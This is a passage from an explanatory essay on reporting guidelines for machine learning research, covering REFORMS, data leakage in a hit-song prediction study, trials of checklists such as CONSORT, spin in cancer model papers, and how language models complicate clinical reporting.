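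Neither review can show whether DECIDE-AI improves reporting. Many of the glaucoma papers and at least three of the six respiratory failure studies came out before it did, and no author in the glaucoma review cited it. Testing its effect would require comparing reporting scores for recent live studies whose authors used the checklist with scores for similar studies whose authors didn't.

Such a reviewer would have to check that the studies belong in the sample. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* includes a completed DECIDE-AI checklist, but the researchers tested the model on written cases, and no patient's care depended on its answers. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* applies the guideline to a program that uses fixed rules, with no AI, to manage the blood thinner warfarin.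 *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), also a study of written cases, includes a table labeled as the DECIDE-AI checklist, but its items don't match the published ones. For example, its item 11 is the sample size justification, while the published item 11 covers changes made to the system during the study.

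## REFORMS: machine learning used as scientific evidence

The four clinical checklists cover systems for use with patients. Researchers in other fields use machine learning to predict civil wars, hit songs and the spread of social media posts, and their readers also need to know how widely a result applies. REFORMS is a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning in any field, including medicine. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) presented it as a set of reporting standards. The final version, *REFORMS* (2024), calls the items recommendations and covers how to conduct a study as well as how to report it.

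### What counts as machine-learning-based science

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "machine-learning-based science" for research in which a model's performance is evidence for a scientific claim. In the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, many researchers tried to predict children's life outcomes from the same dataset, and the accuracy of their models helped to show how predictable lives are.

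A typical conference paper on machine learning methods aims instead to show that a new technique beats older ones on a benchmark, a shared dataset for comparing methods. The higher score is the claim, and the benchmark needn't represent any population. Kapoor and colleagues say this is why an earlier checklist, from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, has no question about the population or distribution that a claim covers. A scientific claim makes little sense without that information. For example, "lives are hard to predict" could be about one country's children in one decade or about everybody.

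Companies also make predictions with no scientific aim, which Kapoor and colleagues call predictive analytics. A social media company that predicts clicks on advertisements only needs to know which of its models works best on its own users, and it soon sees whether they clicked. This feedback tests the models better than any checklist could. Readers of a scientific paper seldom get such feedback, because they may never see the model make another prediction.

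The line between predictive analytics and scientific claims isn't always clear. A hospital that tests Epic's sepsis model on its own wards before switching it on is doing something close to predictive analytics, but a paper that presents the same test as evidence about hospitals in general makes a scientific claim. Kapoor and colleagues describe foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses) as a grey area, and leave authors and referees to decide whether the checklist is useful for them. A company can change such a model without adequate notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the study. Kapoor and colleagues also expect the checklist to be less useful where results are easy to check, for example when a laboratory can test the properties of a new drug.

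### The 32 items

The items follow the order of a study, in eight modules.

| Module | Items | What authors report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Study goals | 3 | The population the claim is about, why they chose it, and why they used machine learning |
| 2. Computational reproducibility | 5 | Data, code, computing equipment, instructions, and a script that regenerates the results |
| 3. Data quality | 7 | Sources, sampling frame, outcome, sample size, missing data, suitability and representativeness |
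| 4. Data preprocessing | 3 | Exclusions, corrupt records and every change to the raw data |
| 5. Modelling | 6 | The models, how the researchers chose, tuned and tested them, and the baselines for comparison |
| 6. Data leakage | 3 | Why the test doesn't give the model information it shouldn't have |
| 7. Metrics and uncertainty | 3 | Performance measures, uncertainty estimates and statistical tests |
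| 8. Generalisability and limitations | 2 | Evidence of external validity, and contexts where the findings shouldn't hold |

Module 2 requires more than most authors provide. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, and 93% of those authors did not. Even willing authors struggle to make their results reproducible. Two editors of a journal issue on the Fragile Families Challenge spent 13 months trying to regenerate the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

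Three REFORMS items link a paper's claim to its data. Authors state the population or distribution the claim is about (item 1a) and the sampling frame, which is the list or pool from which they drew their sample (3b), then argue that this pool represents the population (3g). Suppose a psychologist makes a claim about teenagers based on 5,000 users of one app. The population is teenagers and the sampling frame is the app's users, so under item 3g she has to explain why teenagers who use the app resemble those who don't. Increasing the sample to 500,000 users would make her estimate look much more precise, but it would still exclude teenagers who don't use the app.

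TRIPOD+AI also has researchers describe how representative their data are, but REFORMS explicitly ties that description to the claim. It doesn't require a representative sample. Kapoor and colleagues accept that an unrepresentative sample can be fine for comparisons within it, and that researchers sometimes choose a population because they have data on it, and can give that reason under item 1b.

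Exclusions can narrow the claim too. Under item 4a, authors explain which cases they left out and why. Kapoor and colleagues describe research on predicting how far a social media post will spread, in which predictability depended heavily on the minimum popularity a post needed to be included. A conclusion that the spread of posts is predictable would need to include that threshold.

Item 3d covers the outcome. Researchers often want to study something they can't observe directly, called a construct, so they measure a stand-in for it. School grades can stand in for academic performance, for example, but they also reflect how generously teachers mark. Under this item, authors define the outcome they measured and note where it might differ from the construct. The clinical checklists also call for a definition of the outcome or reference standard, but REFORMS is more explicit that a precisely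 defined outcome can still measure the wrong thing.

Under item 7b, authors report uncertainty estimates, such as confidence intervals, and explain how they calculated them. A model's score can vary with the training data, the test data and the random starting point for training, so an interval that accounts for only one of these will be too narrow. Kapoor and colleagues prefer uncertainty estimates to statistical tests alone.

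Item 8a covers evidence of external validity, meaning how far the findings apply to the target population and to other populations, outcomes and contexts. What would count as evidence depends on the kind of claim:

- **A pattern in the world.** One study found that the median sender of US political campaign emails in the 2020 election cycle used sensationalist clickbait in 37% of them. The question is whether other election cycles look similar.
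- **A particular trained model.** Another team built a model to warn medical centres of influenza outbreaks. Here readers need to know whether the same model works in other years.
- **A procedure for training models.** A third team tested a way of assigning refugees to places where they were likely to find work. Its members recommended the approach to governments, not the specific model they had trained.

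The distinction helps in interpreting results for the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which each hospital trains on its own data. Good results from four health systems are evidence about Epic's training procedure, but weaker evidence about the particular model a fifth hospital would train.

Authors can satisfy item 8a with test results from new data or with an argument from earlier research. The argument takes much less work, so readers should check which one a paper provides.

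### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model benefits from information that it wouldn't have in real use, which usually makes its test score too high. REFORMS has an item for each of the three main kinds of leakage.

Item 6a covers steps that mix the training and test data, such as using all the data to choose which inputs to include. Item 6b covers duplicates and related cases. If a hospital's collection has five images from each patient and researchers divide the images at random, many patients will have images in both the training and test data. Item 6c covers inputs that give away the answer. According to Kapoor and colleagues, one input to Epic's sepsis model was whether a patient had been prescribed antibiotics. Doctors typically prescribe these after diagnosing sepsis, so the model was credited with detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

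### The hit-song study

Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023), in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, played 24 songs to 33 people wearing heart-rate sensors. A streaming service had chosen the songs and labelled 13 as hits, each with more than 700,000 streams, and 11 as flops. A commercial platform converted the heart data into a score called immersion, intended to reflect attention and emotion. A simple regression model using two measures based on this score identified hits with 69% accuracy, compared with 54% for calling every song a hit.

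Merritt and colleagues recognised that 24 songs are too few for machine learning, so they used software to generate 10,000 synthetic observations with the same averages and correlations as the real ones. They trained a model on half of these and tested it on the other half, where its accuracy was 97.2%. It also classified 23 of the 24 real songs correctly.

Neither test included a new song. The researchers had generated all 10,000 observations from the same 24 songs, about 400 per song, before dividing them into training and test sets. The test set therefore contained many near-copies of the training data, and both sets came from the 24 real songs. Nearly all the weight in the final model went to k-nearest neighbours, a method that classifies a case by finding the most similar cases in the training data. This method does very well when the test contains near-copies of the training data.

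Researchers at Princeton University corrected the error and found that the accuracy was "little better than random", though they give no exact figure. They also showed that a model could reach 100% on the synthetic data, which makes 97% much less impressive. A sound evaluation would first set aside some real songs, then generate synthetic data from the rest and test the model on the held-out songs.

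The synthetic data also made the accuracy estimate look more precise than it was. A fair test with 23 correct answers out of 24 would have given a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to almost 100%. The same calculation with 5,000 synthetic test cases gives an interval about one percentage point wide, although the researchers still had only 24 songs.

REFORMS might have helped here, because item 6a would have required the authors to argue that no information from the test set had reached the training set, and in trying to do so they might have noticed the problem. More disclosure about the order of their steps would not have helped, since the paper already explains that they generated the data and then used one half for training and the other for testing. The Princeton researchers also complain that the paper came without the code, which item 2b requires, and that it mentions "neural"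 or "brain" 70 times but "heart" or "cardiac" only five times. The researchers could rerun the analysis because Merritt and colleagues had published their data.

### Leakage in other fields

The first version of Kapoor and Narayanan's survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), found errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. The total was 294 papers in the published version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), which drew on 22 earlier articles that had reported problems in their own fields. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which the two researchers last updated in May 2024, includes 648 affected papers from 30 fields.

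These figures don't measure what share of machine learning research has leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for articles that reported errors rather than sampling research at random, and they describe their total as a lower bound. One review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648 papers. The share of affected papers varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 on neuroimaging to all 17 on satellite imaging.

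The totals also depend on a broad definition of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include test sets that don't match the population in the claim, which earlier researchers did not. Their example is a study of autism that left out borderline cases, the hardest to diagnose. In diagnostic testing, this is known as the spectrum effect. It can mislead readers as badly as other kinds of leakage, but the remedy is different, because the researchers could narrow their claim to clear-cut cases.

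Some kinds of leakage have little effect on results. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effects of different kinds across 2,047 datasets. Using the test data when compressing many inputs into a few had a very small standardised effect of 0.08. For the group of errors that includes this one, the inflation in AUC fell to 0.001 in datasets of 2,000 cases. Some of the 648 papers may therefore have reached the right conclusion despite leakage.

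In other cases the conclusion depended entirely on the error. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four claimed that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older method, and all four had leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantively better. The researchers had to examine the code and data to find these errors, so the items in module 2 matter even to readers who never run any code.

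### Where the findings should not hold

*Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, the AI Snake Oil post that launched the checklist, separates errors in carrying out a study from errors in interpreting it. Researchers who make the second kind may report a model's accuracy correctly but overstate where and when it works. Even if the hit-song model really had been 97% accurate on new songs from the same streaming service, Merritt and colleagues would still have had to decide what to claim about other music and other listeners.

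Item 8b of REFORMS has authors name "contexts in which the authors do not expect the study's findings to hold". None of the four clinical checklists includes such an item. They have authors discuss limitations, which are weaknesses of the study, but an author can admit a weakness without narrowing the claim.

Merritt and colleagues did this. In their limitations paragraph, they admit that the sample was small, so they couldn't assess whether the findings generalise to larger song databases, but then say the results would probably be similarly accurate for other songs. They also admit that they had no outside sample and might have overfitted the data, meaning that the model had learnt quirks of these 24 songs. An assessor scoring the paper for limitations would have to pass it. But the paper doesn't identify any song, listener or streaming service for which the model should fail, and Pirchner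 (2023), in *Machine learning helps researchers identify hit songs with 97% accuracy*, told readers of the publisher's news site that the method could predict hits with close-to-perfect accuracy.

To satisfy item 8b, the paper might have said that the model wasn't expected to work for people who already knew a song, since their responses had been excluded, or for songs with close to 700,000 streams. Another team could test either statement. A streaming service could also see that the claim doesn't cover its listeners, who know many of the songs.

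Kapoor and colleagues took the idea partly from psychologists who wanted every empirical paper to include a statement of "constraints on generality". They argue that authors are best placed to know where their claims stop applying. That is often true, because authors know which cases they dropped and which settings gave them trouble. However, authors also have the most to lose from a narrow claim, and they can satisfy the item by ruling out only contexts that nobody cares about, as the hit-song paper could have done by excluding medieval church music.

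Even a sincere answer to item 8b leaves many populations and settings unaddressed. If researchers test a model in two hospitals and say they don't expect it to work in children, readers still don't know whether it works for adults in a third hospital. Item 8b works best alongside item 1a, where researchers have to say which population their claim covers.

### How 19 researchers agreed on the items

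Nineteen researchers developed and wrote REFORMS, whereas the four clinical guidelines each drew on surveys of more than 100 experts. According to the project's website, Princeton University's *REFORMS*, the researchers came together after a workshop on reproducibility that most of them had spoken at or organised.

Kapoor and colleagues started from the steps of a typical machine learning study and three existing checklists: TRIPOD 2015, the NeurIPS checklist and CLAIM. After an online discussion, they edited the list together, removed items that would apply to only a few studies, and independently flagged any that were unclear. They describe no outside panel, ratings or threshold for keeping an item. Even fairly modest projects can include ratings. Workshop participants scored the draft recommendations for *Machine Learning Applications in Population and Public Health*, for example.

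A small group can move faster and produce a more coherent list, and many of the REFORMS items rest on published evidence of errors, which a vote can't supply. But agreement within the group can't establish whether other researchers find the items necessary or even understand them. Ten of the 19 researchers list computer science as their field, and most of the others are social scientists. None lists law, ecology or chemistry, though the checklist is meant for those fields too.

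### Who uses REFORMS

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that journals could require the checklist, but evidence that any do so is hard to find. The uptake that is easy to document is among people who compile or write about guidelines. The EQUATOR Network's *REFORMS* entry puts the checklist in the main database of health research guidelines. The entry describes REFORMS as applying to the data, procedures and statistical analyses, although the checklist also has items on the population in the claim and the limits of the findings. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a guideline for using language models in health economics, includes REFORMS among the guidelines its developers reviewed.

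The rival CREMLS checklist has clearer backing from journals than REFORMS. According to *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)*, all the journals of JMIR Publications, which specialises in digital health, have officially adopted it.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have scored a set of papers against REFORMS, so nobody knows how often papers satisfy item 8b or any other item. The nearest evidence comes from *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis*, a review that used CREMLS. Every study in the review reported the model's intended use, but none gave the information needed to detect whether new data had drifted from the data the researchers used. In 93% of the studies, the researchers didn't discuss the consequences of the model's errors.

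*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls REFORMS more comprehensive than any earlier checklist but objects that someone who had fabricated results could fill it in just as easily as a simpler one. That is true of every reporting guideline, although fraud would take more work if journals required the code, data and script in module 2 and someone ran them. Kapoor and colleagues let authors and referees decide which items are relevant to a study, so anyone measuring adherence must first decide which items each paper could have skipped.

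## Whether guidelines change what authors report and conclude

An adherence score shows how much authors report, but not whether a guideline led them to report it. A team that states its software version might have done so without seeing CONSORT-AI. Adherence scores also don't show whether authors who report everything draw more careful conclusions. Most of the evidence on both points concerns CONSORT and other checklists that predate the AI versions, because researchers have had decades to study them.

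### Papers and journals that use guidelines

*Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* compared 27 articles on laboratory anaesthesia research that mentioned using a reporting guideline with 577 that didn't. Reporting in the 27 wasn't meaningfully more complete. With so few articles in that group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and even a large one might only have shown that careful researchers are more likely to cite guidelines.

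The study also compared journals that endorsed guidelines for this kind of research with journals that did not. Endorsement seems to have affected whether authors cited a guideline much more than what they reported. In the endorsing journals, 59% of articles named a guideline, compared with 0.8% in the others. Most reporting items showed no significant difference, and articles in the endorsing journals were less likely to explain how the researchers had randomly assigned animals to groups.

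Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, report more favourable results. They summarise a Cochrane systematic review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 randomised trials. Reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of these differences were statistically significant. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately.

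The two exceptions matter for the scope of a claim. Endorsing journals did no better at describing the treatments (ratio 1.00) and slightly worse at giving participants' eligibility criteria (0.95, though the interval runs from 0.56 to 1.62). Endorsement may therefore have helped readers judge whether a trial was fair, but not which patients its result applies to.

None of the evaluations was a randomised trial. Journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT, and one with its own statisticians may both endorse the checklist and publish better reports for other reasons. A sentence in the instructions to authors was also enough for a journal to count as an endorser, so the comparison can't show what strict enforcement would do. Three of the five reviewers were on CONSORT's executive, although they are frank about these weaknesses. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research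 by journals* describes a later review by Stevens and colleagues, which covered nine other guidelines and reached no firm conclusion about endorsement. There is almost no evidence on CONSORT-AI, since only two of the trials that Martindale and colleagues scored came from journals that required it.

### The rise across 21,041 trial reports

In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check 21,041 open-access trial reports against CONSORT. The model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each item separately against the full article. Articles from 1966 to 1990 met 27.3% of the items, those from the 1990s met 33.9%, and those from 2010 to 2024 met 57.0%. The figure for the 2000s must be about 45%, judging from the size of the last increase.

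The timing is consistent with an effect of CONSORT, which was first published in 1996 and revised in 2001 and 2010, but the analysis has no comparison group. CONSORT was available for every trial report published since 1996, and other things changed over the same period. Journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and they moved online, where a longer methods section costs less to publish. Either change could have raised the score without CONSORT.

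The mix of articles may also have changed. Pharmacology trials met 35% of the items over the whole period, while trials in urology and nephrology met 63%. If neither field improved, but pharmacology's share of the articles fell from 80% to 20% and urology and nephrology made up the rest, the average would still rise from about 41% to 57%. To isolate the effect of CONSORT, researchers would need a comparison, such as journals that adopted the checklist at different times.

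The model's decisions also need some caution. Human reviewers checked a sample of them from 70 articles and judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% incorrect. The model tended to mark an item as missing when the event it covers, such as a change to the trial's outcomes, hadn't happened, so Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four items. Inapplicable items also make the CONSORT-AI reviews hard to compare.

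The model's finding that only 1.6% of the articles discussed external validity looks especially doubtful, because all 42 of the AI trials that Shahzad and colleagues scored satisfied the equivalent item. AI researchers are unlikely to be that much more conscientious than everyone else, so the two teams probably applied very different standards.

### Experiments with authors, reviewers and editors

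Several teams have run experiments that randomly assign manuscripts, so that careful authors are as likely as careless ones to get help with a checklist. Because the control group can also read a published guideline, the teams have tested ways of getting people to use one.

Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, tested COBWEB, a tool that shows authors reporting guidance while they write, on 41 public health students. Each student had four hours to write six parts of a methods section from a real trial protocol. For three randomly chosen parts, the tool displayed the relevant CONSORT item, a list of the details to include, and an example of good reporting. For the other three, the student saw an empty box.

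Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tried something similar with researchers writing up their own studies. Half received a Word template containing the checklist items, and the other half received only a recommendation of which guideline to use.

In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) worked with the journal PLOS ONE on studies of live animals. The journal asked half the authors, when they submitted, to fill in ARRIVE, the checklist for animal research, and to give the manuscript page that dealt with each item.

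*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials in which the researchers emailed some peer reviewers the 10 most important and poorly reported guideline items and asked them to check that the manuscript covered each one. One trial used CONSORT, the guideline for trial results, and the other used SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols.

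Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, used 46 journals to recruit authors who were revising trial reports. Half could use a website that combined CONSORT and the extensions relevant to their trial into a single checklist. The others could use the site only to draw a diagram of how patients had moved through the trial.

In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a researcher who knew CONSORT well read each manuscript, looked for eight core items, and wrote the authors a list of what was missing. The journal's editor sent this list with the reviewers' comments.

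The table gives each group's average score as a share of the maximum.

| Trial | Help provided | Reports analysed | With help | Without | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Prompts and examples while writing | 41 | 71% | 50% | 21 (15 to 27) |
| Struthers and colleagues | Template while writing | 37 | 57% | 50% | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| Hair and colleagues | Checklist at submission | 672 | No report complete | No report complete | None |
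| Speich and colleagues, results | Email to reviewers | 243 | 69% | 67% | 3 (−3 to 8) |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Email to reviewers | 178 | 46% | 46% | 0.5 (−5 to 6) |
| Hopewell and colleagues | Customised checklist at revision | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Blanco and colleagues | Expert's requests at revision | 24 | 88% | 71% | 18 (4 to 32), adjusted for starting score |

The results without a clear benefit differ in how large a benefit they rule out. Hopewell and colleagues had hoped for a gain of 15 percentage points. They lost more than a third of their manuscripts from the analysis, but the upper end of their interval is still only 10 points, so the website almost certainly didn't achieve the gain they had hoped for. Struthers and colleagues can rule out much less. Only 37 of the 130 authors who joined their trial sent in a finished manuscript, and their interval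 includes a gain of 18 points. Templates might work quite well, and a trial with so few manuscripts could easily have missed the effect.

Hair and colleagues used a very strict standard, passing a paper only if it satisfied every applicable part of a 38-part checklist. When they looked at the parts separately, one had improved. The share of papers that adequately described how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could fill in the page numbers without changing the manuscript.

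COBWEB had the clearest success, but under easy conditions. The students were given a protocol, had a supervisor present and did not have to agree on the text with co-authors. Researchers who would use such a tool in a supervised session may ignore it in their normal work.

Hopewell and colleagues suggest that help at the revision stage may come too late, because the paper is already written. That is plausible, but Blanco and colleagues also intervened at that stage, and reporting in their study improved a good deal. A more likely explanation is that authors in Blanco's study got requests about their own paper, in a letter from the editor who would decide whether to publish it, and these are much harder to ignore than a general list. One sample request told authors to specify who didn't know which treatment each patient received, and not just to call the trial "double-blind".

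Every author in that trial had already submitted a completed CONSORT checklist, but before peer review the manuscripts adequately reported, on average, only between four and five of the eight core items. An editor who requires the checklist but doesn't compare it with the manuscript can't assume that the paper contains what the checklist lists.

Blanco's result is still fragile. It comes from 24 manuscripts, one journal and one expert. The journal rejected six of the manuscripts after review, which left no revised version to score, so the researchers gave each one eight minus its original score. A manuscript that began with two items therefore counted as if it had ended with six. The researchers treated rejecting a badly reported trial as a kind of editorial success, even though its authors had added nothing to the manuscript.

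The method is also time-consuming, at an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. A journal that reviewed 500 trials a year would need about 725 hours of expert time.

Other trials also suggest that expertise matters more than a checklist. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled two studies in which reviewers used a reporting checklist, covering 152 manuscripts, and found no clear effect on the final papers. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) tested both a checklist and the addition of a statistician to the reviewers, and the improvement in reporting came from adding the statistician.

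WebCONSORT's organisers had to exclude 127 of 324 manuscripts, mostly because they weren't reports of randomised trials, even though the journals had clear instructions to send only those. In more than a fifth of the remaining manuscripts, the authors chose an extension that didn't apply or missed one that did. AI researchers must similarly choose among TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI, CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI, and several of the papers in earlier sections used the wrong one.

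These trials provide little evidence about whether guidelines change what authors conclude. Barnes and colleagues scored only the methods section, Blanco and colleagues only items from the methods and results, and Struthers and colleagues only the title, methods and results. A paper in any of the three trials could have received full marks even if its conclusion recommended the treatment for patients everywhere.

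### What counts as spin

Researchers call this kind of overstatement spin. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition that includes the phrase "a way to distort science reporting without actually lying". Spin can be unintentional, because an author who has spent three years on a model may sincerely believe that it is ready for use.

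Dhiman and colleagues divide spin into three kinds:

- **Misleading reporting** covers results that authors leave out or add without saying so. One team in their review planned five machine learning models and reported two.
- **Misleading interpretation** covers inferences that the analysis can't support, such as calling a model superior because it has a higher AUC when no one has checked its calibration.
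- **Misleading extrapolation** covers claims that go beyond the evidence, such as recommending a model for clinical practice when it has never left the dataset it came from.

The scope of a claim falls mainly under extrapolation, which few items in the tools for detecting spin cover. *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses*, a study of reviews of root canal treatment, used a well-known list of 28 kinds of spin in full papers. Five of the 28 concern extrapolation, as do three of the 21 in the version for abstracts.

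Spin also varies with the type of study. According to *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports on the subject, trial authors are tempted to present a treatment favourably when the result wasn't statistically significant, while those reporting observational studies are more likely to imply causation that their design can't show.

Studies of prediction models often have no treatment to defend or cause to establish, so descriptions of spin based on treatments or causal claims don't fit them well. No formal framework for spin in prediction models existed when Dhiman and colleagues began their review, so they adapted frameworks written for other kinds of study. Reviewers can now use the SPIN-PM (SPIN-Prediction Models) framework to find spin in these papers and its "facilitators", presumably the features of a study that make spin easier.

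Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare‐Associated Infection Prediction*, plan to apply SPIN-PM to models that predict which intensive care patients will catch an infection. Their definition of spin includes any reporting practice that leads readers to overestimate a model's transportability, which is how well it works on patients from elsewhere. A paper can therefore contain spin even if all its numbers are correct, because readers may misjudge where those numbers apply.

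The plan also shows how easily people confuse spin with incomplete reporting, though a paper can have either without the other. Its abstract presents SPIN-PM as a way to assess reporting quality, but its methods section uses it to look for spin.

### Spin in 62 cancer papers

Dhiman and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from the first eight months of 2019 that used machine learning to build models that predict outcomes such as survival, mostly in people with cancer. They searched each paper for strong words such as "novel", "accurate", "optimal" and "excellent", and read the context to decide whether the methods and results justified them. At least one such word was unjustified in 35 papers (56%), including 17 papers where an unjustified word appeared in the abstract.

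The 56% figure is the review's best known but perhaps not its most useful. It depends on the reviewers' judgment of what a word implies, and it counts an unjustified "novel" the same as an unjustified "accurate". The papers' comparisons and recommendations are more informative.

Of the 36 papers that developed more than one model, 32 compared them in the discussion. None of the 32 had listed the comparison as an aim or calculated how many patients were needed to detect a difference. Twelve directly claimed that machine learning had outperformed regression. Dhiman and colleagues consider many of these comparisons unfair, because the papers' authors used machine learning models that could fit curved relationships and interactions but hadn't tried to add any to the regression model.

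Nineteen papers claimed their model was better than published ones. Yet of the 32 papers that discussed earlier models, only one tested an earlier model and a new one on the same data. The others took the old model's score from the paper that introduced it. Scores from different sets of patients can't be compared directly, as the varying results for Epic's sepsis model show.

Eleven papers concluded that the next step was to use the model in clinical practice. Six of these had developed a model without any external evaluation. None of the eleven had measured whether using the model would lead to better decisions, and eight hadn't assessed calibration.

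Results also didn't match the methods section in 15 papers (24%), mostly because the authors had added analyses they hadn't mentioned there. The review's abstract gives this figure as 27%.

These papers are now seven years old, and their authors could use TRIPOD 2015 but not TRIPOD+AI. Dhiman and colleagues expected that spin had worsened since then because of the many papers published during the pandemic, but they couldn't test this with their sample. They intended their findings to inform TRIPOD+AI, and Collins and Moons were on the review team. The team recommended considering authors' language in the new guidance, but the finished checklist sets no limit on conclusions.

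### Adherence and spin in the same papers

Researchers could test whether fuller reporting goes with more modest conclusions by scoring the same papers for both. The cancer review contains a small part of this comparison. Only five of its 62 papers reported following a reporting guideline, and two of those five are among the reviewers' published examples of unjustified language. One cited TRIPOD and concluded from discrimination alone that a neural network "outperforms logistic regression." The other cited a checklist for observational studies and described its work as a pilot study, but called its neural network superior to conventional regression.

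Three of the five also included analyses that their methods sections didn't mention, compared with 10 of the other 57. But only four papers in the review included calibration in their model comparisons, and two of those were among the five. Authors who cite a guideline may well give readers more evidence while overstating what it means.

Five papers are far too few to establish a rate, and a paper can cite a guideline without following it. A better answer may not need much new work, because the cancer review belongs to a larger project that also assessed reporting quality in machine learning studies of cancer. Anyone with both sets of scores could check whether papers with more complete reporting had less spin. Sciurti and colleagues also plan to record guideline adherence and spin for each study they include.

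Even a strong association would have the same weakness as the comparison of journals, since cautious authors may report more and claim less whichever checklist they use. Researchers could adapt Blanco's method to test cause and effect. An expert would ask half the authors to complete their reporting, and the other half to do the same and narrow any conclusion that went beyond the patients and setting they had studied. Assessors who didn't know which request each author had received would then score the revised conclusions.

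### Whether readers can correct an overstated conclusion

Defenders of reporting guidelines can reply that the guidelines are meant to inform readers, not to control what authors conclude. Hopewell and colleagues explain that a trial report must contain enough information "for the reader to assess the validity, generalizability, and applicability" of the results. On this view, it doesn't matter very much if authors overstate their findings in the last paragraph. A hospital manager who can see that a model was tested in two hospitals, and worked badly in one of them, can ignore the sentence that recommends it for everyone. If the paper leaves out the results for each hospital, even a modest conclusion won't help her much.

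There are good reasons for guidelines to specify what authors report and leave the conclusions to them. An assessor can check fairly quickly whether a paper states its eligibility criteria, but deciding whether a conclusion goes too far takes judgement, and experts will disagree. Authors also know things about their model that aren't in the tables, and the discussion section is a reasonable place to argue for the model. Full reporting lets other people challenge those arguments, including peer reviewers and editors, who can ask for changes before publication.

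The reply holds only if the information is in the paper, and it was missing from the eight cancer papers that recommended clinical use without assessing calibration. This is arguably a reason to enforce guidelines rather than give up on them, but the trials of checklists suggest that enforcement takes an expert's time, which most journals don't provide.

It also assumes that people read the paper. Many read only the abstract, which tends to repeat the paper's claims without their qualifications. Of the 62 cancer papers, 11 reported calibration in the main text but only three did so in the abstract. Half of the abstracts that gave a measure of discrimination didn't indicate its uncertainty. Twelve abstracts recommended using the model in clinical practice, about the same number as in the main text. TRIPOD+AI's list for abstracts doesn't help much here because it omits limitations.

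Finally, the reader has to know what to look for. A statistician will notice that a high AUC doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, but a busy doctor may not. Someone who reads only a news story, such as the one about the hit-song model, has no way to notice.

Researchers could test how far the defenders of full reporting are right by giving doctors two versions of a paper, one fully reported and one without the details of patients and sites. Both versions would have the same overstated conclusion, and the doctors would be asked whether they would use the model at their own hospital. If full reporting works as its defenders hope, doctors whose patients differ from those in the study should be noticeably more reluctant after reading the complete version.

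## Clinical guidelines applied to language models

Full reporting helps only if readers can tell which system the researchers tested. This is harder with a language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, because knowing its name is not enough to predict its behaviour. Two hospitals could both test "GPT-4" on similar patients and get different results because they gave it different instructions, or because the provider replaced the model between the two tests. The clinical guidelines were written mostly for systems that do one job with one kind of input, such as finding tumours in scans.

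### What changes with a language model

The developers of a sepsis model choose its task when they build it. A general-purpose language model has no single medical purpose, so a hospital that buys access to one chooses the task by writing instructions in ordinary language.

Users also decide what information the model receives. One patient may type only "my chest hurts", while another gives her age, her medication and how long the pain has lasted. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models' accuracy varied by 8% to 50% depending on how well someone had optimised the question, and by 5% to 18% depending on the order of the same information.

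A language model can give different answers to the same question. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "viral" a probability of 80% and "bacterial" 20%, a ratio of 4 to 1. At temperature T the ratio becomes 4^(1/T). At a temperature of 0.5 the ratio is 16 to 1, so the model writes "viral" 94% of the time. At a temperature of 2 the ratio is 2 to 1, and the model writes "viral" 67% of the time.

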